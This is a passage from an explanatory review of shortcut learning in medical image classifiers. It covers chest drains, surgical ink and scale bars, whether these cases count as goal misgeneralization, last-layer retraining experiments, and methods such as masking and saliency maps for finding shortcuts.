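Researchers need drain labels for patients without pneumothorax to fill that group, and good ones are scarce. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the NIH images. For CheXpert, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues relied on two data science students with no experience of medical imaging. The students labelled the images independently, then reviewed their disagreements. They discarded an image if they still couldn't agree, and stopped when they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. This probably favoured images with obvious drains.

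Other teams have trained networks to do the labelling. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they kept only images with very high or very low drain scores. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector that found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The researchers then used it to label the rest of the NIH collection and images from other hospitals, and they acknowledge that these unchecked labels may contain errors.

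Random errors in the drain labels can't explain why networks do worse on undrained patients, because such errors would make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, that the true AUCs are 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and that one drain label in ten is wrong. About 31% of the patients labelled "no drain" would actually have one, and the AUC for that group would rise to 0.82. The AUC for the group labelled "drain" would hardly change.

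Systematic labeling mistakes could make a network do worse on the "no drain" group. If students overlook drains mainly in dark or blurred X-rays, that group ends up with more poor images, and the network might do badly on them because of their quality alone.

It would be better to compare X-rays of the same patient from before and after a drain was inserted. When the drain works, the layer of air shrinks, so a network that relied only on the air should give the second image a lower score. If the score rose instead, the drain would be a likely cause, though other things might also have changed between the images, such as the patient's position or the X-ray machine. Digitally adding a drain to an otherwise unchanged image would avoid this problem, if the result looked realistic.

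### The same moles with and without ink

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen, for example before removing it. A model could therefore learn to use ink as a shortcut for detecting melanoma, just as it could use a drain for pneumothorax. But ink is easy to add to the skin without changing the mole, so an experiment can isolate its effect much more easily than that of a drain.

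In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved in Europe as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) labelled with diagnoses. The researchers chose 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles. They photographed each lesion with and without ink on the skin, then made a third set by cropping the marked pictures to show only the lesion.

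| Images of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and added 41 false alarms. Harder moles can't explain the extra errors, because the network was tested on the same moles with and without ink. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings. The rise in sensitivity means little, because it comes from one melanoma that the network missed without ink and flagged with it.

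The AUC fell much less than the specificity, because ink pushed many benign moles' scores over the fixed threshold but changed the ranking only a little. Even when all the lesions had ink, melanomas scored higher than benign moles in 92% of pairs.

Cropping the images removes the ink, but it also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. Either of these other changes could have helped the network, which raised only 3 false alarms on the cropped images, compared with 17 on unmarked skin. Removing the ink therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement from 58 false alarms to 3. The comparison between the first two rows isolates the ink's effect.

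This experiment shows that ink changed the network's answers, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suggest, without giving a count, that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make it a shortcut. Alternatively, dermatologists treat some blue areas within a lesion as a warning sign of melanoma, and a network that had learned this might mistake violet ink for pigment, even if it had never seen a surgical marking in training. That would be closer to a missing ability, because the network would be failing to tell ink from pigment.

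The drain studies compared the kinds of patients hospitals actually see, so they give a better idea than the ink experiment of who would be harmed, though they reveal less about the cause. In the ink experiment, the researchers marked every lesion, which let them measure how strongly ink affects the network but not how often it misleads doctors in a clinic. That depends on how often doctors photograph moles after marking them.

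### How good is the evidence about rulers?

The ruler is probably the most often repeated example of a shortcut in medical AI, and Shah and colleagues include it in their list. They cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters about skin cancer software. Its published summary covers the promise and pitfalls of such tools but doesn't mention rulers.

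Shah and colleagues repeat the team's observation without saying how many images it involved or how many benign lesions the algorithm got wrong. Kelly and colleagues report the same observation but cite a different paper, the 2017 study of skin cancer classification by Esteva and colleagues. Kuprel, Novoa and Ko co-wrote both that study and the 2018 reply, so the two citations may refer to the same algorithm. Kelly and colleagues add that rulers were associated with cancer in the data, but they don't give figures either.

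The algorithm more often called lesions malignant when a ruler was in the image, but this alone does not show that the ruler influenced it, because a perfect classifier could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 of 100 lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10 of 100 photographed without one. A classifier that diagnosed every lesion correctly would call the images with rulers malignant four times as often, even if it ignored the ruler. To show that the ruler influences the answer, researchers would have to compare lesions with the same diagnosis or, better, add a ruler to an existing image.

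In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did the second of these with scale bars, the printed rulers that some cameras add to a picture. They tested a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles. This made six altered sets, which together with the unaltered set came to 910 images.

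Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953, and it flagged 13 of the 107 benign moles. Four of the six bars lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With each of these four, the network flagged at least 60 of the benign moles, and with one it flagged all of them. None of the six bars significantly changed the sensitivity, although a test with only 23 melanomas could easily miss a moderate change.

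This is far better evidence than the original ruler story, though it concerns a different network. It also complicates the description "detects rulers". Two of the six bars didn't significantly lower the specificity, so the network seems to have responded to some feature of particular bars, perhaps their colour, thickness or position. Two bars significantly worsened the ranking, one lowering the AUC to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, at which the scores held almost no information about the diagnosis. At least two of the bars that caused many false alarms therefore left the ranking largely intact.

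As with ink, we don't know how often these scale bars appeared beside melanomas in training, and an unfamiliar object can disrupt a network's predictions for other reasons. Still, the significant changes were all increases in false alarms, as we would expect if the network had learned to associate the bars with cancer.

### How well the ink case fits the definition

The ink-marked moles come closest of these cases to goal misgeneralization. The first two rows of the ink table cover the same four groups as the invented marker example. The network correctly classified 100% of melanomas with ink, 96% of melanomas without ink, 46% of benign moles with ink and 84% of benign moles without ink.

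The capability condition, which is the hardest to establish for the other models, is fairly well supported here. The network still had an AUC of 0.922 in the new setting, marked skin. Raising the threshold is about the lightest tuning possible, because it changes a single number. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a higher threshold would give sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each on the marked images. That is worse than its performance on unmarked skin, but far better than flagging more than half of the benign moles.

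The condition that the network competently pursue some other goal is harder to meet. If each of the four groups counts equally, the network's answers match the diagnosis 81% of the time and the presence of ink only 61% of the time. A pure ink detector would have missed all 23 unmarked melanomas, but this network flagged 22 of them. More accurately, the network bases its answers on the mole itself and also treats ink as evidence of melanoma. If a person did this, we would say they had the right goal but a mistaken belief about ink. A classifier has no separate beliefs and goals, so "partly misgeneralized" is about as much as the definition supports.

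The scale bar that produced an AUC of 0.520 shows the opposite pattern. The network's errors followed the added object more closely, but its scores on those images no longer separated melanomas from benign moles, so changing the threshold would not help. Refitting the final layer might or might not restore that separation.

On current evidence, chest drains fit the wrong-goal explanation less well than ink marks do. The AUC of 0.77 without drains suggests a moderate ability to recognise a collapsed lung, but the published comparisons don't show how much of the performance gap the drain itself causes. Retraining experiments on drains, and on coloured patches in skin images, are more direct evidence of whether the networks had an ability they weren't using.

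Nobody has shown that ink or scale bars predicted melanoma in the training data, which goal misgeneralization would require. Someone with access to the training images could count how many melanomas and benign moles had ink on or near them. If ink was equally common in both, training would not have taught the network to treat it as a sign of cancer, and the false alarms would more likely come from confusing ink with pigment.

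## Does the model already hold the ability it fails to use?

A network that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain may have learned little about lungs, or it may compute good evidence about the lung but give it too little weight. Researchers can test which is true by refitting the network's last layer on images where the shortcut doesn't help (last-layer retraining) and measuring how much the network improves. The improvement is large on photographs of birds but has been less convincing on medical images, where some of it comes from the network labeling images "diseased" more readily.

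### How last-layer retraining works

In most image classifiers, a series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The log-odds of disease are *w · z + b*, where *z* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A feature that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung has no effect on the answer if its weight is zero.

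Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, which changes only the last layer's weights, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first train the whole network as usual on data that contain the shortcut, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Next, they assemble a small set of images in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common, keeping every image from the rarest combination and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. They pass these images through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features. Because there are often fewer images than features, they add a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.

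This refit is close to the quick-tuning test that Shah and colleagues propose. It needs few images and little computing, and it can't create new features, so if the refitted layer recognises the disease, the frozen layers must already have been computing something about it. The refit is a stricter test, because Shah and colleagues would also allow some further training of the whole network. A network can therefore fail it and still be capable in their sense. A network can also pass solely because of its pretraining.

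### Birds on the wrong background

The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. When images were grouped by bird and background, Kirichenko and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 74.9% on its worst group. Refitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%.

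They also trained a network on a version in which the background matched the bird in every image. This network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7% on the grey images, so training with a perfect shortcut had hardly reduced the first network's ability to recognise birds.

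Most of that ability came from earlier training, however. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and refitted its last layer without training the other layers on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the other layers were also trained on Waterbirds. A larger network reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. The larger network's pretraining categories had included many of the same bird species.

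Kirichenko and colleagues found better evidence that a network can learn a skill from data containing a shortcut and then not use it. They trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom one, which determined the label, was a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. When the top digit matched the label in every training example, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet for the digits and the clothes, refitting only the last layer was enough to classify the bottom picture with high accuracy. These networks are real counterparts of the hypothetical network A, which computed features of the disease but used only the marker.

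The recovery was weaker for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that researchers can recover the intended features if the shortcut isn't perfectly reliable or if the intended task isn't far harder than the shortcut. Chest drains meet the first condition, since some patients with a collapsed lung have no drain. The COVID-19 collections, where an image's source almost always indicated the diagnosis, probably meet neither condition.

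### Why chest X-rays improved so little

Izmailov and colleagues applied the method to several datasets, including Waterbirds and the NIH chest X-rays. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. For the X-rays, they calculated one AUC for telling drained patients with a collapsed lung from patients without a collapsed lung and another for undrained patients, then reported the lower of the two. Refitting raised it from 0.688 to 0.716, and from 0.713 to 0.725 for a network whose training gave extra weight to the rarer diagnosis.

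Unlike the refit on birds, the refit on X-rays couldn't use a set in which all four combinations of disease and drain were equally common. The drain labels covered only patients with a collapsed lung, and as far as the researchers knew, none of the other patients had a drain. The researchers got the best results by refitting on all the available images, which showed 10,714 patients without a collapsed lung, 204 with a collapsed lung and no drain, and 300 with both. A drain still predicted the disease in these images, so using it still helped the refitted model classify them.

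*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a refit would help little. On two image and two text datasets, refitting did not improve on ordinary training when the groups in the refitting data were as unbalanced as in the training data. The gains from refitting came mainly from better group balance.

Izmailov and colleagues wanted the X-ray network to do better on patients without drains, not to ignore drains altogether. A drain is good evidence of a collapsed lung if no healthy patient has one, and the network can use it without harming anyone else's diagnosis. Refitting often failed to improve results for patients without drains, so they suggest that the original network may already have weighted its features correctly. If so, the network had no hidden skill to uncover, and its poor results on these patients came from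 features that carry too little information about the lung or from X-rays that are hard for anyone to read, rather than from a wrong goal.

Another of their results suggests that the network had learned something medical. They refitted the last layers of many networks before and after training on the X-rays, and the trained version did better every time. The features that training added might describe lungs, but they might also describe drains or other signs of treatment.

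A fairer test would use only undrained patients, 204 with a collapsed lung and 204 without. No image would show a drain, so the model could not rely on one. Someone would first have to check the 204 controls for drains, since nobody had labelled drains in those images.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) could fill all four groups. They used 20,394 photographs of skin lesions, 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. To create the missing group, they digitally pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for retraining the last layer and 479 for the test.

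They refitted the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each group, and did the same for Waterbirds. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Landbird on land | 99.56% | 95.56% |
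| Landbird on water | 86.49% | 91.33% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.86% | 92.55% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.53% | 95.07% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the result Le and colleagues focus on, rose by more than 21 percentage points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17. If the two kinds of lesion count equally, accuracy on images without a patch rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The network now calls more lesions of both kinds malignant, so most of the apparent recovery comes from a shift in its decision threshold.

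The change in prevalence explains why. The training images without a patch showed about four benign lesions for every malignant one. In the refitting set the numbers were equal, so refitting multiplied the model's baseline odds of malignancy for an image without a patch by roughly four, before considering the lesion itself.

A rough calculation suggests that the refit revealed no unused skill on these images. If the network's scores for benign and malignant lesions follow bell curves with equal spread, the accuracies in the table imply an AUC of about 0.92 before the refit and 0.90 after it. With its original weights and a lower threshold, the network could have matched the refit's 77.72% accuracy on benign lesions while catching about 88% of malignant ones, slightly more than after the refit.

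The original network also didn't rely only on patches. If it had, it would have called nearly every lesion with a patch benign, and its accuracy on malignant lesions with a pasted patch would have been close to zero. Its accuracy was 65.00%, almost the same as on malignant lesions without a patch. Either the network gave patches little weight, or the pasted patches didn't look enough like real ones to trigger the shortcut.

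The second possibility might also explain the odd result of 98.61% after refitting. In the refitting set, all patches on malignant lesions were pasted, while all those on benign lesions were real. If pasting leaves visible traces, the refitted layer could have learned to treat them as a sign of cancer, which would be a new shortcut. Real patches might also be associated with a particular kind of patient or camera. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would help separate these explanations.

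The Waterbirds results follow a different pattern. Before refitting, the network labeled too many birds as landbirds on land backgrounds and too many as waterbirds on water backgrounds. Afterwards, it answered "waterbird" more often on land and less often on water. Changing the decision threshold would have shifted both rates in the same direction, so the refit must have reduced the influence of the background.

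Even so, the same bell-curve calculation suggests that the network ranked the birds within each background about equally well before and after, with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The background therefore shifts the scores of all the birds on it by a similar amount, so comparing birds on the same background shows the network's skill without retraining. The pneumonia model's AUC within a single hospital is the same kind of evidence.

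Kina and Petersen's prevalence adjustment uses this idea, correcting predictions separately for patients with and without the shortcut. In their tests with chest drains as the shortcut, it outperformed all the methods they compared it with by large margins.

### What a fair test needs

The bird, drain and skin studies each lack something that a test of unused ability requires. Researchers should also refit the pretrained network that the suspect network started from. In the Waterbirds refits, the pretrained network reached 88.2%. Without that figure, one might credit training on birds with all of the 92.9% that the bird-trained network reached.

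The tuning set should also be small. Izmailov and colleagues' X-ray refit used 11,218 images, although only 504 of them showed a collapsed lung. With a set that large, a refit might build a fair classifier out of features that are each only weakly related to the disease. Le and colleagues' 240 images are closer to what Shah and colleagues mean by quick tuning. However, failure is harder to interpret with a small set, because a few dozen malignant lesions may not be enough to identify the useful features among thousands. Researchers could repeat the refit with 50, 100, 200 and 400 images and plot how fast each network improves. A network that already has the skill should outperform the comparison network early on, though its lead may shrink as the number of images grows.

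The skin study also shows why the performance measure shouldn't depend on a threshold. AUC is suitable if researchers calculate it separately for images with and without the shortcut, since pooling the groups would again reward a network for recognising the shortcut. If the original network already has a high AUC within each group, it is using its ability, and its errors come from the shortcut raising or lowering its output. Refitting is most informative when the AUC within each group is poor, because the network could then have an ability it isn't using. The hip fracture model, with an AUC of 0.52 on matched patients, is one such case.

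### When the disease features can't be recovered

Training on a shortcut can also leave a network worse at the intended task than it was before. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, relate this to two kinds of noise. Core noise measures how far the label departs from what a perfect reading of the real features would give, for example because of labelling errors. Spurious noise measures how loosely the shortcut follows the label. In their simplified linear network, the training loss is lowest when the network gives the real features a share α of the total weight:

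α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

Here η_core and η_spu are the standard deviations of the core noise and the spurious noise. α is 80% if the shortcut is twice as noisy as the real features, 20% if the real features are twice as noisy as the shortcut, and zero if the shortcut is perfect while the labels contain errors. When α is small, a refit has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the leftover traces of the shortcut. Ye and colleagues prove that refitting is close to optimal when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but can fall far short when it is much larger.

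They tested this on image networks by training them with some labels flipped, refitting the last layer of both the trained network and the pretrained one it started from, and comparing the two. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the birds appear against the wrong background, training with correct labels improved worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. Training with 10% of the labels flipped lowered it by 5.5 points. Training began to do harm when about 6% of the labels were flipped, just above the 5% of birds with the wrong background. On stacked pictures like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

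In medical data, the labels may often be wrong more often than the shortcut is. Cohen and colleagues found that the NIH labels often disagree with other labels for the same images. A drain or a hospital's marker, by contrast, is usually easy to see. If the labels are the less reliable of the two, a failed refit would be unsurprising, and it would point to a capability failure that training had caused or worsened. On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues prevented much of this damage by extracting some features without the labels and freezing them before training. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%.

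The amount of data also matters. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial problems that let the researchers control how hard the real feature and the shortcut were to learn. Simpler and more reliable shortcuts slowed the learning of the real feature. With an endless supply of new examples, the networks still learned the real feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was 99% reliable, but with limited data they did worse. A hospital with a few hundred confirmed cases would be training on limited data.

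Sometimes the information is present but the last layer can't separate it from the shortcut. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, different neurons learned the shortcut and the real feature, so a refit could lower the weights on the shortcut neurons without changing the others. In Le and colleagues' skin network, some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, but a third group responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and otherwise to the patch. The refit set 96% of the weights to zero but kept some of these mixed neurons. The evidence comes from heat maps, which Le and colleagues admit may be inaccurate.

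Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace such mixing to a standard step called global average pooling. Just before the last layer, many networks have a grid of values for each feature that shows how strongly it responds at each place in the image. Pooling replaces the grid with its average. A feature that responds to a lung's edge in one corner and to a tube in another then becomes a single number, so the last layer cannot weight the two responses separately.

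Chew and Wang took stacked pictures and replaced either the real half or the shortcut half with one from another example. Replacing the real half accounted for 69.9% of the total change in output for the original network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. When they also replaced the pooling step with one that learns which places in the image to use, the share rose to 95.2%, about the same as for a network trained without a useful shortcut (95.6%). Last-layer retraining alone had therefore left much of what the earlier layers contained unused. But the new pooling step has more adjustable parts, so it is harder to argue that a network that succeeds with it could already do the task.

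### When every collapsed lung has a drain

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. The training set was 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so a drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. The researchers froze RAD-DINO, a network that others had pretrained on chest X-rays without disease labels, and trained only a last layer on its features.

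Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, while training the same kind of last layer on balanced data gave 56.0%. The frozen features were identical, so the difference must come from how the last layer weighted them. The features therefore held some information about collapsed lungs that ordinary training had left unused.

Fel and colleagues then tried to recover it without balancing the training set. They estimated a "drain direction" *v*, the average difference between the features of patients with and without a drain, using 600 other X-rays in which drains were equally common among patients with and without a collapsed lung. In the simplest version, they trained the last layer on the original 1,152 images with an added penalty proportional to (*w · v*)². If *w · v* is zero, moving an image's features along the drain direction doesn't change the answer. Training with this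 penalty closed most of the gap to the balanced result.

The researchers also had a language model look at what individual features highlighted and pick out those that seemed to mark tubes or other irrelevant cues. Penalties based on its choices matched the balanced result in several cases and sometimes exceeded it. This version found the directions without drain labels, but it still benefited from them because the researchers had used them to balance the 600 images and to choose the settings on a validation set.

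The penalty works because patients with a drain can still have a visibly collapsed lung. In ordinary training, the model can fit the labels with little use of that evidence when the drain already predicts them. Once the penalty discourages use of the drain, training on the same labels shifts the last layer toward features of the lung, or toward some other cue that the penalty doesn't cover.

Even the balanced result is modest. Each test group had only 25 patients, so the lowest accuracy among the four groups will usually fall below the network's true accuracy. Random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 40% on average, and a classifier that was right two thirds of the time in every group would give about 57%. The features may therefore be enough to classify roughly two patients in three correctly, at least when the last layer can only take a weighted sum of them. Fel and colleagues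 report accuracy, so part of the improvement from 33.3% could come from shifting the scores of drained and undrained patients, as in Waterbirds.

The result fits the wrong-goal explanation better than the hip fracture study does, because the balanced data revealed an ability that the original last layer had failed to use. However, the frozen network had never trained on the pneumothorax labels, so its ability came from pretraining. With so few X-rays, it would very probably outperform a network trained from scratch, which is the comparison Shah and colleagues ask for. A stricter test would compare a trained network with its own starting point. The experiment can't show by that standard that training on drained patients teaches a network to recognise a collapsed lung, because Fel and colleagues trained only the last layer, which a refit discards.

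## Which tests exposed the shortcuts, and can they tell the two failures apart?

Refitting the last layer can reveal an ability that a network doesn't use, but researchers must suspect a particular shortcut before they can choose suitable images for the refit. Several other tests can find or confirm a shortcut. Most show that a cue is available to a network or that the network responds to it, and very few measure what the network could do without it.

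### Tests at other hospitals

An external test is the easiest check to set up because nobody has to guess what might go wrong, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions on chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and then tested them on NIH images. The networks trained on complete images had external AUCs between 0.56 for pneumothorax and 0.72 for effusion and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), well below their results on the Spanish images.

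Shortcuts that no longer worked could explain the drop, but so could different labels or different patients. The researchers also trained networks on images with everything except the lungs blacked out, so these networks could not have learned to rely on a marker at the edge of the image. Their external AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.60, lower than those of the ordinary networks for every condition except pneumothorax. This may be partly because the external images were complete, while the training images showed no shoulders or borders. A score near chance at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a network had learned to rely on a marker.

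A good score on external data can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks on Stanford X-rays. On NIH images, these networks still did much better on collapsed lungs with a drain than on those without. If 80% of the collapsed lungs at a new hospital had drains, the networks' overall AUC would be about 0.78. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the networks had transferred fairly well.

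### Testing the records and the dataset

If a hospital has recorded the suspected confounder, researchers can build a matched test set, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures. They can also fit a model to the recorded variables without the images. For the Spanish X-rays, Sourget and colleagues used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. They got AUCs of 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia.

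These figures are a useful baseline. A network with an AUC of 0.75 for effusion would do only slightly better than a prediction based on three facts from the patient's file. But the baseline doesn't show that an image network uses those facts, and it can't account for anything the hospital didn't record.

Image contrast and sharpness are cues that hospitals rarely record. Zhang and colleagues detected both in COVIDx using networks they call "shortcut detectives". To train these networks, they randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and taught the networks to tell the halves apart.

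Each detective had to pass two tests before the researchers used it. First, it had to fail to separate the positive and negative cases in the Henry Ford images, which came from the same hospitals. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. Second, it had to separate the two groups completely once the researchers added the alteration to one of them, and every detective did.

The detectives separated the positive and negative images in COVIDx but found no comparable difference in three collections that medical professionals had assembled, where the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. They also distinguished real X-rays from computer-generated ones. The contrast detective's AUC on that task was 0.05, which is nearly perfect separation with the labels reversed.

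A detective has the advantage that it can examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It can't show whether a later model will use the cue, though the COVIDx network's poor external results suggest that this network did. Researchers also choose which cues to test for, so a dataset that passes the contrast and sharpness tests could still have a hospital token in the corner of every positive image.

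### Hiding the organ

Masking requires less guesswork about the shortcut. The researcher only has to know where the disease should be visible, black out that part of the image and see whether the network still gets the answer right. If it does, it must be using something else.

Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 of the Spanish X-rays. They made five versions of the dataset: complete images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, images without a rectangular area containing the lungs, and images with only that area. Removing the whole rectangle hides the lungs' shape, which would still be visible if only the lungs were blacked out. They trained a network on each version and tested it on all five.

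Every network did well on images masked in the same way as its training images. For effusion, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even the networks trained without the rectangle around the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each condition, with the lowest for pneumonia. All these AUCs were higher than those from birth year, sex and beam direction.

For all five conditions, the networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near or below 0.5.

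Some cues outside the lungs could be medically relevant. The heart lies between the lungs, so removing the lungs from an image leaves most of the evidence for cardiomegaly. The fluid in an effusion collects around the lung, where a tight outline may miss it. To check this, the researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. The networks were evidently using information that this doctor could not see or would not have used.

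The poor results on the lungs alone are harder to interpret. Chance performance could mean that the network can't recognise an effusion. But the network was trained on complete X-rays, never on lungs against a black background, so it could also fail on these images even if it can recognise an effusion from the lungs in a complete X-ray.

Masking can also miss a shortcut. The same study included 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the pale cup in the middle of the disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

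| Training and test images | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc removed | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc removed | 0.44 |

The networks did best with only the disc and close to chance without it, roughly as expected if they had learned the right thing. Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area, but only in the glaucoma images. For the network trained on discs alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. A slightly larger circle adds no evidence of glaucoma, so the network must have learned to associate size with the disease.

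The cue was inside the region the researchers had assumed to be safe, so masking the area around that region could not have revealed it. The test may exaggerate the problem for ordinary networks, because cutting out the disc along its edge makes its size unusually easy to measure. Still, disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data.

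### Saliency maps and the unsuspected shortcut

A saliency map appears to solve this problem, because it can highlight any part of the image. An auditor could notice from a few dozen maps that the network responds to a corner of the image. Several well-known shortcuts were found in roughly this way.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a shortcut to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

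To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They considered a network reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did. They then compared four kinds of saliency map, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

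On hand X-rays containing the tag, maps from networks that relied on it scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest type of map scored slightly higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). An auditor who trusted these maps would have wrongly concluded that a sound network used the tag.

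If the auditor looks only at images without the tag, the map can't highlight it. None of the four kinds reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Sourget and colleagues met similar limits with SHAP, a method that hides patches of the image and measures how the output changes. It showed that their network used pacemakers as well as the heart to detect cardiomegaly. That is easy to understand, but SHAP also highlighted parts of the image's edge for no apparent reason. In the eye photographs it highlighted the optic disc, which looks reassuring if you don't know about the size test.

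Adebayo and colleagues also tried two other explanation methods. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a given answer. They returned more tagged training images when the test image had a tag, so this method also depends on someone choosing the right test image.

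Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
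| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the faulty model. Saliency maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them without a warning gave the faulty model a 3 instead of a 4. But a 3 means they were undecided, and a hospital would probably not withdraw a model because of that. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse than these participants did with dog images.

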